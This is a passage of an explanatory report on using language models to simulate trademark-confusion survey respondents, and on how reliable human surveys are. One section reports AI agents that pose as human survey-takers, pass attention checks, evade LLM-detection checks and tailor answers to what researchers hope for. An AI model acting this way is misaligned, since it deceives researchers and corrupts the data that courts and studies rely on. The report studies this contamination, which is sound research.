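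The surveys also included six easier terms, such as SUN CHIPS and MACADAMIA NUTS. Beebe and colleagues call the two sets of results on these terms virtually identical. That is true for most of the terms, but the share of respondents who called GOURMET POPCORN generic rose from 72 to 86 percent. Beebe and colleagues suspect that the results for PRETZEL CRISPS changed so much because people with weak beliefs give different answers on different occasions, but they can't prove it without retesting Jay's sample.

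This matters for choosing test items for a model. Two surveys that cover mostly obvious brands and common words will agree closely, and a model that can tell Sun Chips from macadamia nuts will agree with both. The benchmark would look reliable but show little about how the model handles the names that people dispute in court.

The WINEBUD repeat came closer, at 17.7 percent compared with 24 percent in the original. The gap is still about two and a half standard errors, so random sampling probably doesn't explain all of it.

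Both repeats came out lower than the original, and in both cases a company that wanted a high number had paid for the original. Two cases prove little, and the MTurk samples may have differed from the originals in other ways. But we would expect such a gap if companies tend to submit surveys that help them and keep the others private. Beebe and colleagues say that plaintiffs are unlikely to rely on unhelpful surveys, and that lawyers often use surveys to plan their strategy before trial. If so, a researcher who collects results from court opinions would get a skewed sample, and a perfectly accurate model would appear to underestimate confusion.

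Small changes in method can also shift the result for the same pair of names. When Paynter added the words "Soft Drink" beneath the names on each slip, the share who mistook Chero-Cola for Coca-Cola rose from 28 to 68 percent. His groups may have been small, though, since one of his figures, 81.8 percent, matches nine people out of eleven. In the vodka experiment, 24.5 percent said "same company" with the usual answer choices and 35.4 percent did so on the seven-point scale. Although that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.093), the higher figure would be more useful to a lawyer trying to prove confusion.

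### Judges' doubts and the experts' reply

Judges have long been suspicious of trademark surveys. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote of the "tricks of the survey researcher's black arts". Simonson and Kivetz, in *Demand Effects in Likelihood of Confusion Surveys*, discuss one reason courts exclude surveys or give them little weight: respondents pick up cues from the questions and procedure. Judges have also shaped how surveys are designed. DeRosia (2019), in *Fixing Ever-Ready*, argues that once a court praises a method, other courts credit surveys that follow it, so nearly all confusion surveys now use either the Eveready or the Squirt format. Sharing these formats makes results easier to compare, but a court's approval doesn't show that a method is accurate.

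In 2020 the US Supreme Court relied heavily on a survey when it decided that Booking.com could be a trademark. In the survey, 74.8 percent of respondents thought "Booking.com" was a brand name, but 33 percent thought the same of "Washingmachine.com", although no such company existed. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed this out in his dissent. Beebe and colleagues note in a commentary that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, also warned against giving surveys too much weight.

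It isn't obvious how to correct for the 33 percent. Subtracting it leaves about 42 percent, less than half, but subtraction removes too much, as it did with the Ever-Ready lamp. If *c* is the share who really know Booking.com as a brand, the same correction gives *c* + 0.33(1 − *c*) = 0.748, so *c* is about 62 percent. The legal question is roughly whether most consumers see the name as a brand, so the choice between two reasonable corrections could change the answer.

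Justice Sotomayor raised a different problem in a separate opinion in Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products, a 2023 case about a dog toy that looks like a whiskey bottle. She urged courts to be particularly cautious about surveys on parodies, because some respondents may wrongly believe that every parody requires the trademark owner's permission. If a survey asks whether Jack Daniel's approved the toy, these people will say yes, and the expert will count their mistake about the law as confusion about the product. Beebe and colleagues likewise expect people's beliefs about legal rules to be especially weak and easy for a survey to influence.

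Defenders of surveys reply that the practice they replaced was worse and that bad surveys can be exposed. Diamond and Franklyn recall in *Trademark Surveys* that each side used to bring its own carefully selected consumers to testify. In a survey, many people answer the same questions without knowing who is paying for it, and the expert has to explain how the respondents were chosen. Jacoby (2002) points out that a control can also rule out other explanations for a result.

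The examples above partly support the defenders. Justice Breyer could criticise the Booking.com survey because it had asked about Washingmachine.com, and Beebe and colleagues could repeat the WINEBUD survey because its expert had disclosed the questions. But disclosure only helps with surveys that someone submits, and it can't ensure that a repeated survey will give the same result. Jay's methods were open enough for others to copy, but their survey produced a figure half the size of hers.

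### AI among the human respondents

New human surveys could avoid the selection problem if researchers published every result. But researchers would probably recruit online, and some online respondents now use AI to answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete surveys on its own. The program assigns itself an age, income and education, stores its earlier answers, and types at a human pace with occasional typos. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also infer what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it.

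Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than keeping a fake account active on a platform that tracks its members' identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as coming from AI agents, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from MTurk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool, and Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the results without access to the tool.

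The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tested 211 people in person, which showed which AI checks real people fail. The five best checks flagged 2.4 percent of the in-person participants, 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, between 8 and 20 percent on five other platforms, and 41 percent on MTurk. The Prolific figure is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person one. Some flagged respondents may have been people who pasted in text, so these figures are not exact counts of AI agents.

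Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent from an expert who knew all their checks, and the checks never caught it. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so using it would currently lose money. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, doubt that cost will protect surveys for long, because AI agents are quickly getting cheaper. They suggest physical checks such as eye tracking, but warn that these would drive away people with reasons to avoid identification, such as undocumented workers. A survey without them may no longer represent the relevant buyers.

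Many people also take surveys themselves but ask a chatbot for help. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) studied 250 survey participants and found that under 10 percent of those on Prolific and over 80 percent of those on MTurk gave AI-assisted answers. They found no AI agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Eveready surveys are especially exposed because they rely on open-ended questions. Even before ChatGPT, Beebe and colleagues dropped 30 people from the WINEBUD survey for answering in bad faith. Some had typed the citation of the court case, presumably after searching for the name online.

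AI answers could raise or lower the net confusion that a survey measures. In the earlier Ever-Ready lamp example, 25 percent of the test group and 10 percent of the control group were confused, a net of 15 points. If AI agents that always answer correctly make up 6 percent of each group, net confusion falls slightly, to 14.1 points. If they make up 41 percent, it falls to 8.9. But if the 6 percent guess the survey's purpose and give the confused answer only when they see the disputed name, net confusion rises to 20.1 points. This case is extreme, but it shows that a control group does not correct for respondents who work out which group they are in.

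Contamination is also a problem for tests of simulated respondents. If language models wrote some of the "human" answers, another language model may match them because the two have similar training. The simulation would then seem more accurate as the human data got worse. Researchers can reduce this risk by using surveys from before about 2022, but the model being tested is more likely to have memorised those. A new survey conducted in person would avoid both problems but cost more.

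### What the benchmark can bear

There is no single true rate of confusion to check a survey against. In the WINEBUD experiment, 17.7 percent of respondents connected the wine with Anheuser-Busch, but only 3.7 percent did so with confidence. In the Squirt case, the figure for Phoenix was 23 percent in the survey and 4.3 percent in the study of actual purchases. Anyone who claims that a model predicts confusion therefore has to specify the format, the questions and the rule for counting answers.

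Even then, the survey percentages only support a rough comparison. A model that predicts 18 percent for WINEBUD is as close to the original survey's 24 percent as the human repeat was, so marking it down would be unreasonable. A prediction of 60 percent would be clearly wrong. For PRETZEL CRISPS, the two human surveys differ so much that almost any prediction between 27 and 55 percent would be defensible.

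The effects of changing a survey make a better test, because researchers can measure them by randomly assigning people to different versions. A good simulator should reproduce these effects. It should produce less confusion in an Eveready survey when few people recognise the older brand. When asked how sure they are, most simulated buyers who connect WINEBUD with Budweiser should say they are guessing or only somewhat sure, and some simulated buyers should call Washingmachine.com a brand. Most of these effects come from only one or two experiments, so their direction is more trustworthy than their exact size. A language model would still be unlikely to reproduce them by accident. Maypo probably appears in a model's training data, so the model could easily name it when shown MAEPOE snack bars, but none of the 100 people in the survey did.

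## How is a language model made to answer like a survey respondent?

To get a confusion rate for MAEPOE snack bars from a language model, a researcher could have it play 100 shoppers one at a time, ask it what share of shoppers would connect the name with Maypo cereal, or calculate the share from the model's internal probabilities. These methods can give very different results, even with the same model. Researchers can also train the model on past surveys or give it the transcript of a long interview with one person.

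### Persona prompts

In a persona prompt, the researcher describes a person, such as a 45-year-old woman on a modest income, and tells the model to answer as her. The researcher writes one description per respondent, usually copying the mix of ages, incomes and other traits from a real sample. Each persona gets a separate session, so one persona's answers can't influence another's. The output looks like ordinary survey data, with a row of answers for each respondent that an expert can code and count.

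The idea dates from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, turned the details of thousands of real survey participants into short first-person backstories ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3 continue the text. They called the results "silicon samples". People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so Argyle and colleagues took the backstories from a nationally representative survey. If *b* stands for a backstory, the simulated vote share is

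P(vote) = Σ P(vote | *b*) × P(*b*).

The survey supplies the right mix of people, P(*b*), but the model still has to be right about how each kind of person votes.

For the 2016 election, GPT-3 estimated Donald Trump's vote share at 43.2 percent, compared with 47.7 percent among the real participants. It matched the individual votes of 97 percent of strong partisans but only 62 percent of independents. For independents in 2020, it matched 53 percent, little better than chance. The backstories included party identification, which nearly determines how a strong partisan votes. Nothing in a typical persona prompt predicts as well whether a shopper will mistake one lamp for another. Isaacson and Botner's experiments suggest that this depends heavily on whether she recognises the older brand, which a list of demographics doesn't include.

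Newer models have their own problems with personas. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real participants. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated opinions as in real ones. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, had the worst results, possibly in part because it answered all of a persona's questions at once.

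Making the answers more random weakens these false correlations but also makes the personas inconsistent. With one open model, several common remedies left test-retest reliability at 33 to 59 percent of that of people who answered the same questions ten days apart. Bang, Kim and Min did better by giving each persona lasting traits, such as a particular disagreement with her party, although their simulated public still differed from a human sample more than a second human sample would. A trademark study might give each simulated buyer a fixed list of brands she recognises.

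Running 10,000 sessions instead of 200 makes the percentage more repeatable but not more accurate, because every session shares the same model's errors. The standard error in the Ever-Ready example was calculated for 200 separate people, so using it for 200 personas would greatly overstate the precision of the result.

### Asking for the percentages

Instead of simulating individual respondents, a researcher can ask the model what percentage of wine buyers would say that Anheuser-Busch puts out WINEBUD. This takes one request instead of hundreds. Bang and colleagues mostly used this method in their work on what a simulated respondent is worth, and found that averaging the answers of sixteen personas did not consistently beat asking directly.

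Models are often better at describing a spread of answers than at producing one. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The probability the model assigned to "heads" was far from the stated bias. The model came much closer when it stated the percentages or wrote out 30 flips in a row.

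They then tested models on surveys of opinions and book preferences. Their error measure is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two distributions to match. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.229 on average, its written sequences by 0.278 and its internal probabilities by 0.550. The internal probabilities were less accurate than dividing the answers equally among the options, which gave an error of 0.363. These models are now old, but the differences show how much a result can depend on the method.

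When a model writes only a percentage, such as "23 percent", it gives no individual answers, so a judge cannot read the reasons behind them and recode them, as the judge in the Squirt case could with women's answers. Asking for the percentage also amounts to asking for the survey's result, which the model may have read in a court opinion.

### Reading the model's probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculate a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Suppose a Squirt question labels its answers A for "same company", B for "different companies" and C for "don't know". If the model gives A a probability of 0.25, the researcher can record 25 percent for "same company" without running the model repeatedly. Argyle and colleagues got their vote shares in a similar way, from the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016,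 I voted for" with each candidate's name.

Using token probabilities works less well with models further trained to follow instructions. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer, using ten such models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated responses. Methods based on token probabilities often did worst, especially with smaller models. They were also unstable when the researchers reversed the answer options or replaced the option names with letters. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between these versions and 0 means chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they had to pick one valid option.

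Making the model pick one option worked best for matching individuals on most of the surveys, while having it state percentages worked best overall for matching groups. Letting the model reason first did not consistently help with either.

Another problem, according to *My Answer is C* (2024), is that the most likely first token often does not match the answer the model goes on to write, particularly on sensitive topics, where it may refuse to answer. The probabilities can still be useful after correction. Meister and colleagues cut GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273 by rescaling them, and Bang and colleagues used rescaled probabilities for their three smallest models, which struggled to state sensible percentages.

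### Fine-tuning on past surveys

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, used 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys. Each example paired a question and a group, such as people living in the American South, with the percentages of that group who chose each answer. Training adjusted the model to reduce

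Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the real share choosing an option, *q* is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options. The total is zero when the two match exactly.

This formula suits minority answers such as confusion because it penalizes underestimating them more than overestimating them by the same amount. If 25 percent of buyers are confused, a prediction of 5 percent has a loss of 0.225, while a prediction of 45 percent has a loss of only 0.086. Training on only the most common answer would instead teach the model to predict that nobody is confused.

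Fine-tuning reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by 32 to 46 percent compared with the best alternatives, and the improvement carried over to new topics and to another institution's survey. On that survey, one large model's error fell from 0.160 to 0.096, still well above the error of 0.033 between two samples of real people.

*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did worse on new questions than on new countries. That is a drawback for trademark work, where every dispute involves a new question about a new pair of products. Someone could instead fine-tune a model on confusion surveys from court opinions, but companies choose which surveys to submit, and the model would also learn the bias in that selection.

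### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, which a researcher builds from that person's interview or earlier answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, mostly about their lives and views. The participants also completed surveys and experiments. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and tested it on questions from the General Social Survey whose answers it had not seen. They have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

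| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, fine-tuned on other participants, with both | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version reported that interview twins were 85 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) repeats the 85 percent figure. The equivalent ratio in the new version is 69.4/79.5, or about 87 percent.

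The twins did well partly because the interviews and the questions covered similar topics. By Park and colleagues' count, the transcripts contained explicit answers to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A life-story interview is unlikely to contain much about whether someone would mistake WINEBUD for a Budweiser product.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, with less familiar questions. The researchers built a digital twin of each participant from answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and their human counterparts was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 74.8 percent, about the same as the 74.6 percent for personas built from demographics alone, while random answers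 scored 62.9 percent. Park and colleagues used a newer model and different materials, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But a confusion survey seems closer to Peng and colleagues' test because its products are unfamiliar.

Two of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured would matter for confusion. In games with real money, twins made more profit-maximising choices than people did, and richer information didn't help. This is a bad sign for a simulation that has to make careless mistakes, although maximising profit isn't the same as reading labels too carefully. Twins also exaggerated the effects of experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 when given demographics alone and 4.9 when given interviews and surveys. Net confusion is also an experimental effect, but twins might exaggerate it less, because the study's measure divides effects by the spread of answers, which was too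 small among the twins.

### Semantic similarity rating

Market researchers often ask people to rate how likely they are to buy a product from 1 to 5. Models that have to reply with a number tend to choose 3. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, have the model write a sentence instead and calculate the rating from that. Their method, semantic similarity rating, has five steps:

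1. The model receives a persona and a product, and writes a short reply about whether it would buy the product.
2. A separate program converts the reply into a vector, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings have similar values. It does the same for five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" to buy.
3. For the reply's vector *v* and each reference vector *w*, the program calculates the cosine similarity, *v*·*w* / (|*v*| |*w*|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.
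4. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, then divides each result by the total, so that the five shares add up to 100 percent.
5. It repeats this with six sets of reference sentences and averages the shares.

Suppose a simulated shopper writes, "I'd give it a try if it's on offer." With invented similarities, one set of reference sentences might give:

| Scale point | Similarity | After subtracting 0.52 | Share |
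|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 30% |

The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, every share would be between 18 and 22 percent and the average would be 3.1, because sentences about buying things all have fairly similar vectors. In a real example from *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026), the five similarities ranged only from 0.812 to 0.895. The subtraction has the drawback of always giving one scale point a share of zero, however ambiguous the reply.

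Maier and colleagues tested semantic similarity rating on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Most people answered 4 or 5. When GPT-4o had to give a number, it mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5. On a scale where 1 means identical distributions, the similarity between GPT-4o's answers and the human answers was 0.26 when it gave numbers directly and 0.88 with semantic similarity rating.

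The researchers report that the method achieves 90 percent of human test-retest reliability. They correlated the simulated and human average ratings across the 57 products, then divided the result by the correlation between the average ratings from two random halves of the human respondents. The figure therefore measures how well the simulation ranks products, not how often it matches individuals. Despite the name "test-retest", nobody repeated a survey on another day. Asking the model directly for numerical ratings already achieved about 80 percent on this measure, so the method improved the spread of ratings much more than the ranking.

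A perfect score can also exceed 100 percent, so a score of 90 percent is not nine-tenths of the way there. In the earlier example of two survey rounds that correlated at 0.81, a flawless predictor would score 111 percent (0.9/0.81). Correlation ignores the overall level, too. A simulator that halved every confusion rate would still have a perfect correlation, but it would turn 24 percent into 12 percent, which could reverse the outcome of a case.

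The personas did help with ranking the products. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from another model's prompts, its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent, although the similarity between its spread of ratings and people's rose from 0.82 to 0.91. The model now rated nearly everything highly, as the human respondents did, and no longer distinguished the products well. With the details included, simulated shoppers' ratings followed human patterns fairly well for age and income, but not reliably for gender, region or ethnicity. A trademark expert who needs answers from women aged 25 and older, as in the Squirt case, therefore can't assume that describing them to the model will produce their answers.

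The researchers adjusted the reference sentences by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the results may not carry over to others. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, a maker of personal-care products. Vera Pichardo tried a variant on 69 written replies covering eight kinds of question, and it gave the expected rating only 65 to 67 percent of the time. Language models that rated the replies directly did so 83 to 87 percent of the time. Such errors can cancel out in a product's average, but the variant's accuracy ranged from 33 to 90 percent depending on the kind of question.

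### Open-ended answers in confusion surveys

Any of these methods except semantic similarity rating can handle a Squirt or Teflon question directly, because the answers come from a short list. Eveready questions are open-ended, and offering a list of companies would give away the names that respondents have to recall.

Researchers have less experience simulating answers to open questions. In *Too Open for Opinion?*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 simulation studies and found that 11 included any open text and only 4 relied mainly on it. They argue for using more open questions, partly because these discourage guessing and reveal answers that nobody thought to list.

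Token probabilities are a poor fit because a company's name usually takes several tokens. "Eveready" and "Ever-Ready" may start with the same token, which then can't distinguish the battery company from the lamp importer. Asking repeatedly for one name can produce too little variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found that models asked repeatedly for one travel destination named very few places, whereas a single request for a whole distribution produced 34 or 35. If a model names the same company in nearly all of 200 sessions, measured confusion will be close to zero or close to 100 percent, depending on which company it names.

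Asking the model to state a distribution of answers avoids that collapse but loses the link between one person's answers. Nearly all the confusion in the lamp survey came from the follow-up question about the company's other products. To get that figure in one request, a researcher would have to ask what share of people would mention batteries or flashlights, which hints at what the researcher is looking for. With separate personas, the researcher can ask each one both questions in turn without giving that hint.

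Someone then has to code the replies. Semantic similarity rating can't do this without changes, because companies are not points on a scale. Also, "Eveready makes it" and "Ever-Ready makes it" would probably have almost the same vector, although only the first is a mistake. Ahnert and colleagues had models write freely and then classify their own text, which worked nearly as well as having them pick an option. But their classifier had a fixed list of answers, while a trademark coder has to recognise that "the flashlight people" means Union Carbide.

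Maier and colleagues describe an earlier marketing study that had a model complete the phrase "[Brand] is similar to" and counted the brands it named. Such counts are not enough to measure confusion either, because shoppers would call Coca-Cola similar to Pepsi without thinking that one company makes both.

Maier and colleagues found that people's comments were often as short as "It's good", while simulated shoppers wrote detailed explanations. A model's fuller explanations would give a coder more information, so recoding answers by their reasons, as the Squirt judge did, could produce different percentages for the model and for people even if their answers to the first question matched exactly.

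## How closely do simulated survey results match real ones?

Researchers usually report a simulator's accuracy as a distance between two sets of percentages. Suh and colleagues, for example, reported an error of 0.096, but a trademark expert can't tell from that figure how many interviews the model could save. Bang and colleagues instead express accuracy as a number of people. A simulator's worth in respondents is the number of randomly chosen real people whose average accuracy it equals.

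### Accuracy measured in people

Even a well-run survey misses the true percentages slightly, because it questions only part of the population. If a share θ of the population would give a certain answer, the squared error of that share in a random sample of *n* people averages θ(1 − θ)/*n*. Adding this up over all the answer options gives V/*n*, where

V = Σ θ(1 − θ).

V is the expected squared error from asking one person. It is zero if everyone gives the same answer and 0.48 if people split 60 to 40.

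G is the simulator's own squared error. To calculate it, researchers take the difference between the predicted and real share for each option, square the differences and add them up. They average both V and G over many questions, because a model can get a single question right by luck. The simulator is as accurate as *r* people when G = V/*r*, so its worth is

*r* = V/G.

Suppose 25 percent of lamp buyers would name the battery company, and a model's predictions for questions like this are typically off by 10 points. With two possible results, confused and not confused, V is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 and G is 2 × 0.10² = 0.02. V / G is 18.75, so the model is as accurate as a survey of about 19 respondents. Halving the error to 5 points would quadruple V / G, making the model as accurate as a survey of 75.

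Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers, ranging from small open models to Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. On 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, the models' estimates were as accurate as a survey of between 6 and 23 respondents, depending on the model. If the best model were as accurate about confusion as about opinions, its estimate would typically be off by about 9 points when the true confusion rate was 25 percent.

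Some much simpler methods did nearly as well as the weaker models. Dividing the answers equally among the options was worth 4 respondents. Using another population's real answers to the same question was worth 10, more than any of the five open models.

The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on 250 questions from polls conducted in October and November 2026, after their training had ended. They ranked in almost the same order as before, so memorisation can't explain most of the differences between them. The numbers were higher than before, probably because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

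The results for individual survey programmes do suggest some memorisation, though:

| Survey programme | Questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 21 | 345 | 56 | 7 |
| OpinionQA (US) | 160 | 79 | 38 | 3 |
| European Social Survey | 160 | 45 | 36 | 7 |
| ISSP (international) | 160 | 27 | 25 | 5 |
| Afrobarometer | 160 | 17 | 16 | 4 |
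| Latinobarómetro | 160 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 140 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The worth of 345 is far higher than any other in the table. Researchers have published General Social Survey results widely for decades, so the model may have seen them in training. With only 21 questions, a few unusually good predictions could also have raised the figure. The lowest figures come from populations that are less well represented online. A trademark expert might face the same problem if the survey's universe consists of people who write little on the internet.

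Polls taken after a model was trained are not entirely new to it, because pollsters repeat questions. In a separate set of weekly US polls, the best model was as informative as 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report, but only 28 on questions that appeared once. Questions in a confusion survey about a new product are more like those that appeared once.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On three questions out of four, the best model did better than its average worth of 23, but the worst tenth of the questions caused half of its squared error. Moderate misses can produce this pattern. If a model is off by 3 points on nine questions and by 9 points on the tenth, the tenth accounts for half of the squared error. A lawyer can't tell from the model's answer whether a particular dispute is one of the bad cases.

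### Why more models barely help

The best weighted combination of the sixteen models was worth 24.8 respondents, compared with 23.2 for the best model alone. Bang and colleagues chose the weights using the real answers, which favors the combination. If the models' errors were unrelated, many would cancel out in an average, and the combination would have been worth 207 respondents. On the new polls, the combination was worth 50 respondents, one more than the best model, compared with the 331 expected if errors were unrelated.

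The reason is that the models make mostly the same errors. For two equally good models whose errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the worth by

2/(1 + ρ).

If two models' errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), using both doubles the worth of using one. At ρ = 0.8, the second model adds only 11 percent. The errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations between 0.68 and 0.81, although different companies built the models. Across all possible pairs, the median gain over the better model alone was 2.7 percent, while asking the same model twice gained 1 to 3 percent. Bang and colleagues think the models probably lack the same information because they draw on much the same public record.

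Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. If a lawyer asks both models about WINEBUD and both answer "about 40 percent", the second answer adds little. Two human surveys can also share errors, for example if both recruit on the same website, but their random sampling errors differ.

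Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found the same pattern with a different method. They built a simulated American public from census records and gave each simulated person political attitudes estimated from about 15,000 real interviews. Combining GPT and Claude barely changed the error, and increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced it only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

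Simulated and real judgments of AI outputs also overlap. Bang and colleagues had twelve models predict which of four chatbot responses people would prefer for each of 130 prompts. Each model was equivalent to 5 to 14 human raters, and all twelve together were equivalent to about 16.

### What real answers add

If a model overestimates two related quantities by similar amounts, a researcher who knows the true value of one can correct most of the error in the other. The researcher starts with the real result for the first and adds the difference the model predicts between the two. When the two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, this multiplies the model's worth by 1/(2(1 − ρ)), which is 2.5 at ρ = 0.8. Below ρ = 0.5, it makes the prediction worse.

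Models can also use real answers placed directly in the prompt. Bang and colleagues tried this on 246 questions from weekly polls by *The Economist* and YouGov:

| Information used to predict a question | Worth |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 alone | 31.2 |
| Combined with twelve other models | 32.7 |
| Given real results for 3 other questions in the survey | 38.5 |
| Given real results for 10 other questions | 45.3 |
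| Given real results for half the survey (about 29 questions) | 50.5 |

The gain came mainly from seeing other results from the same survey, not from more recent news. On four of the five weekly reports, same-survey results raised the model's worth from 30 to 54, while the previous week's report raised it only to 33 and other pollsters' results from the same week only to 31. Some of the improvement from same-survey results may come from learning the pollster's own quirks, since the questions in the prompt and the questions being predicted went to the same sample.

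Closely related questions helped most. Claude Fable 5.2's worth rose from 23 to 125 when the prompt included another question from the same set, such as a set of ratings of several politicians. The list of names in a Teflon survey is also a set of this kind, so real results for the easy names might help a model predict the disputed one, although none of these experiments tested this with trademarks.

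For subgroups, such as younger voters, the model's estimate alone was as informative as polling 27 members of the group. Assuming that every group matches the overall result was as informative as polling 15 members, and giving the model that overall result made its estimate as informative as polling 163. These patterns held when Bang and colleagues applied their procedure unchanged to two later polls.

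An earlier survey that asked the same question is better still. When the pollster had asked it a few days or weeks before, the old result was equivalent to polling 286 respondents, while the best model without that result was equivalent to polling 86. A lawyer who has a recent human survey of the same products has little reason to use a model instead.

### Matching percentages without matching people

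A simulation can match the real percentage for every survey question and still combine answers in ways that no real respondent does. Suppose half of all buyers recognise an older brand, and 25 percent of buyers, all of whom recognise the older brand, confuse a new product with it. A simulation could reproduce both percentages but spread the confusion evenly between buyers who recognise the older brand and buyers who don't. Half of its confused buyers would then not recognise the brand they confuse with the new product.

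Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measure this kind of error in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point, with similar answers close together, and find the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated person. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which shows how far the simulation is from the people it covers worst, and divide it by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours. A result of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, while higher values mean that some real people have no close simulated match.

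Researchers tested six models on two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. For each simulated person, the model received a demographic description and answered the questions one at a time, with up to three of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

For comparison, Kumagae and Kaneko built three simple statistical simulators. The first draws each answer separately from the real survey's percentages, so a simulated person's answers are unrelated to one another. The second, a latent class model, divides the population into two types of people, each with its own answer percentages. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is correlated.

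| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two types of people | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same models with corrected percentages | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, a method that doesn't try to make each simulated person's answers fit together. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kumagae and Kaneko trained and tested the statistical simulators on the same people, while the models had only descriptions and their own training. But even when the correction in the last row gave the models the real percentages too, they still did worse than the copula.

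The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 70B produced people who resembled typical respondents but missed unusual ones. On the election survey, GPT-5.4 nano produced combinations of answers far from those of any real person. Larger models and longer answer histories helped in most cases, but none of the tested settings beat the copula. Three open models still scored above 1 when they generated 10,000 people per group instead of 100.

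This may not matter to a court that wants only the share of respondents who say "same company." It matters more for an Eveready survey, which combines each person's answers to several questions, and for any attempt to find out which buyers are confused.

### Predicting what one person will say

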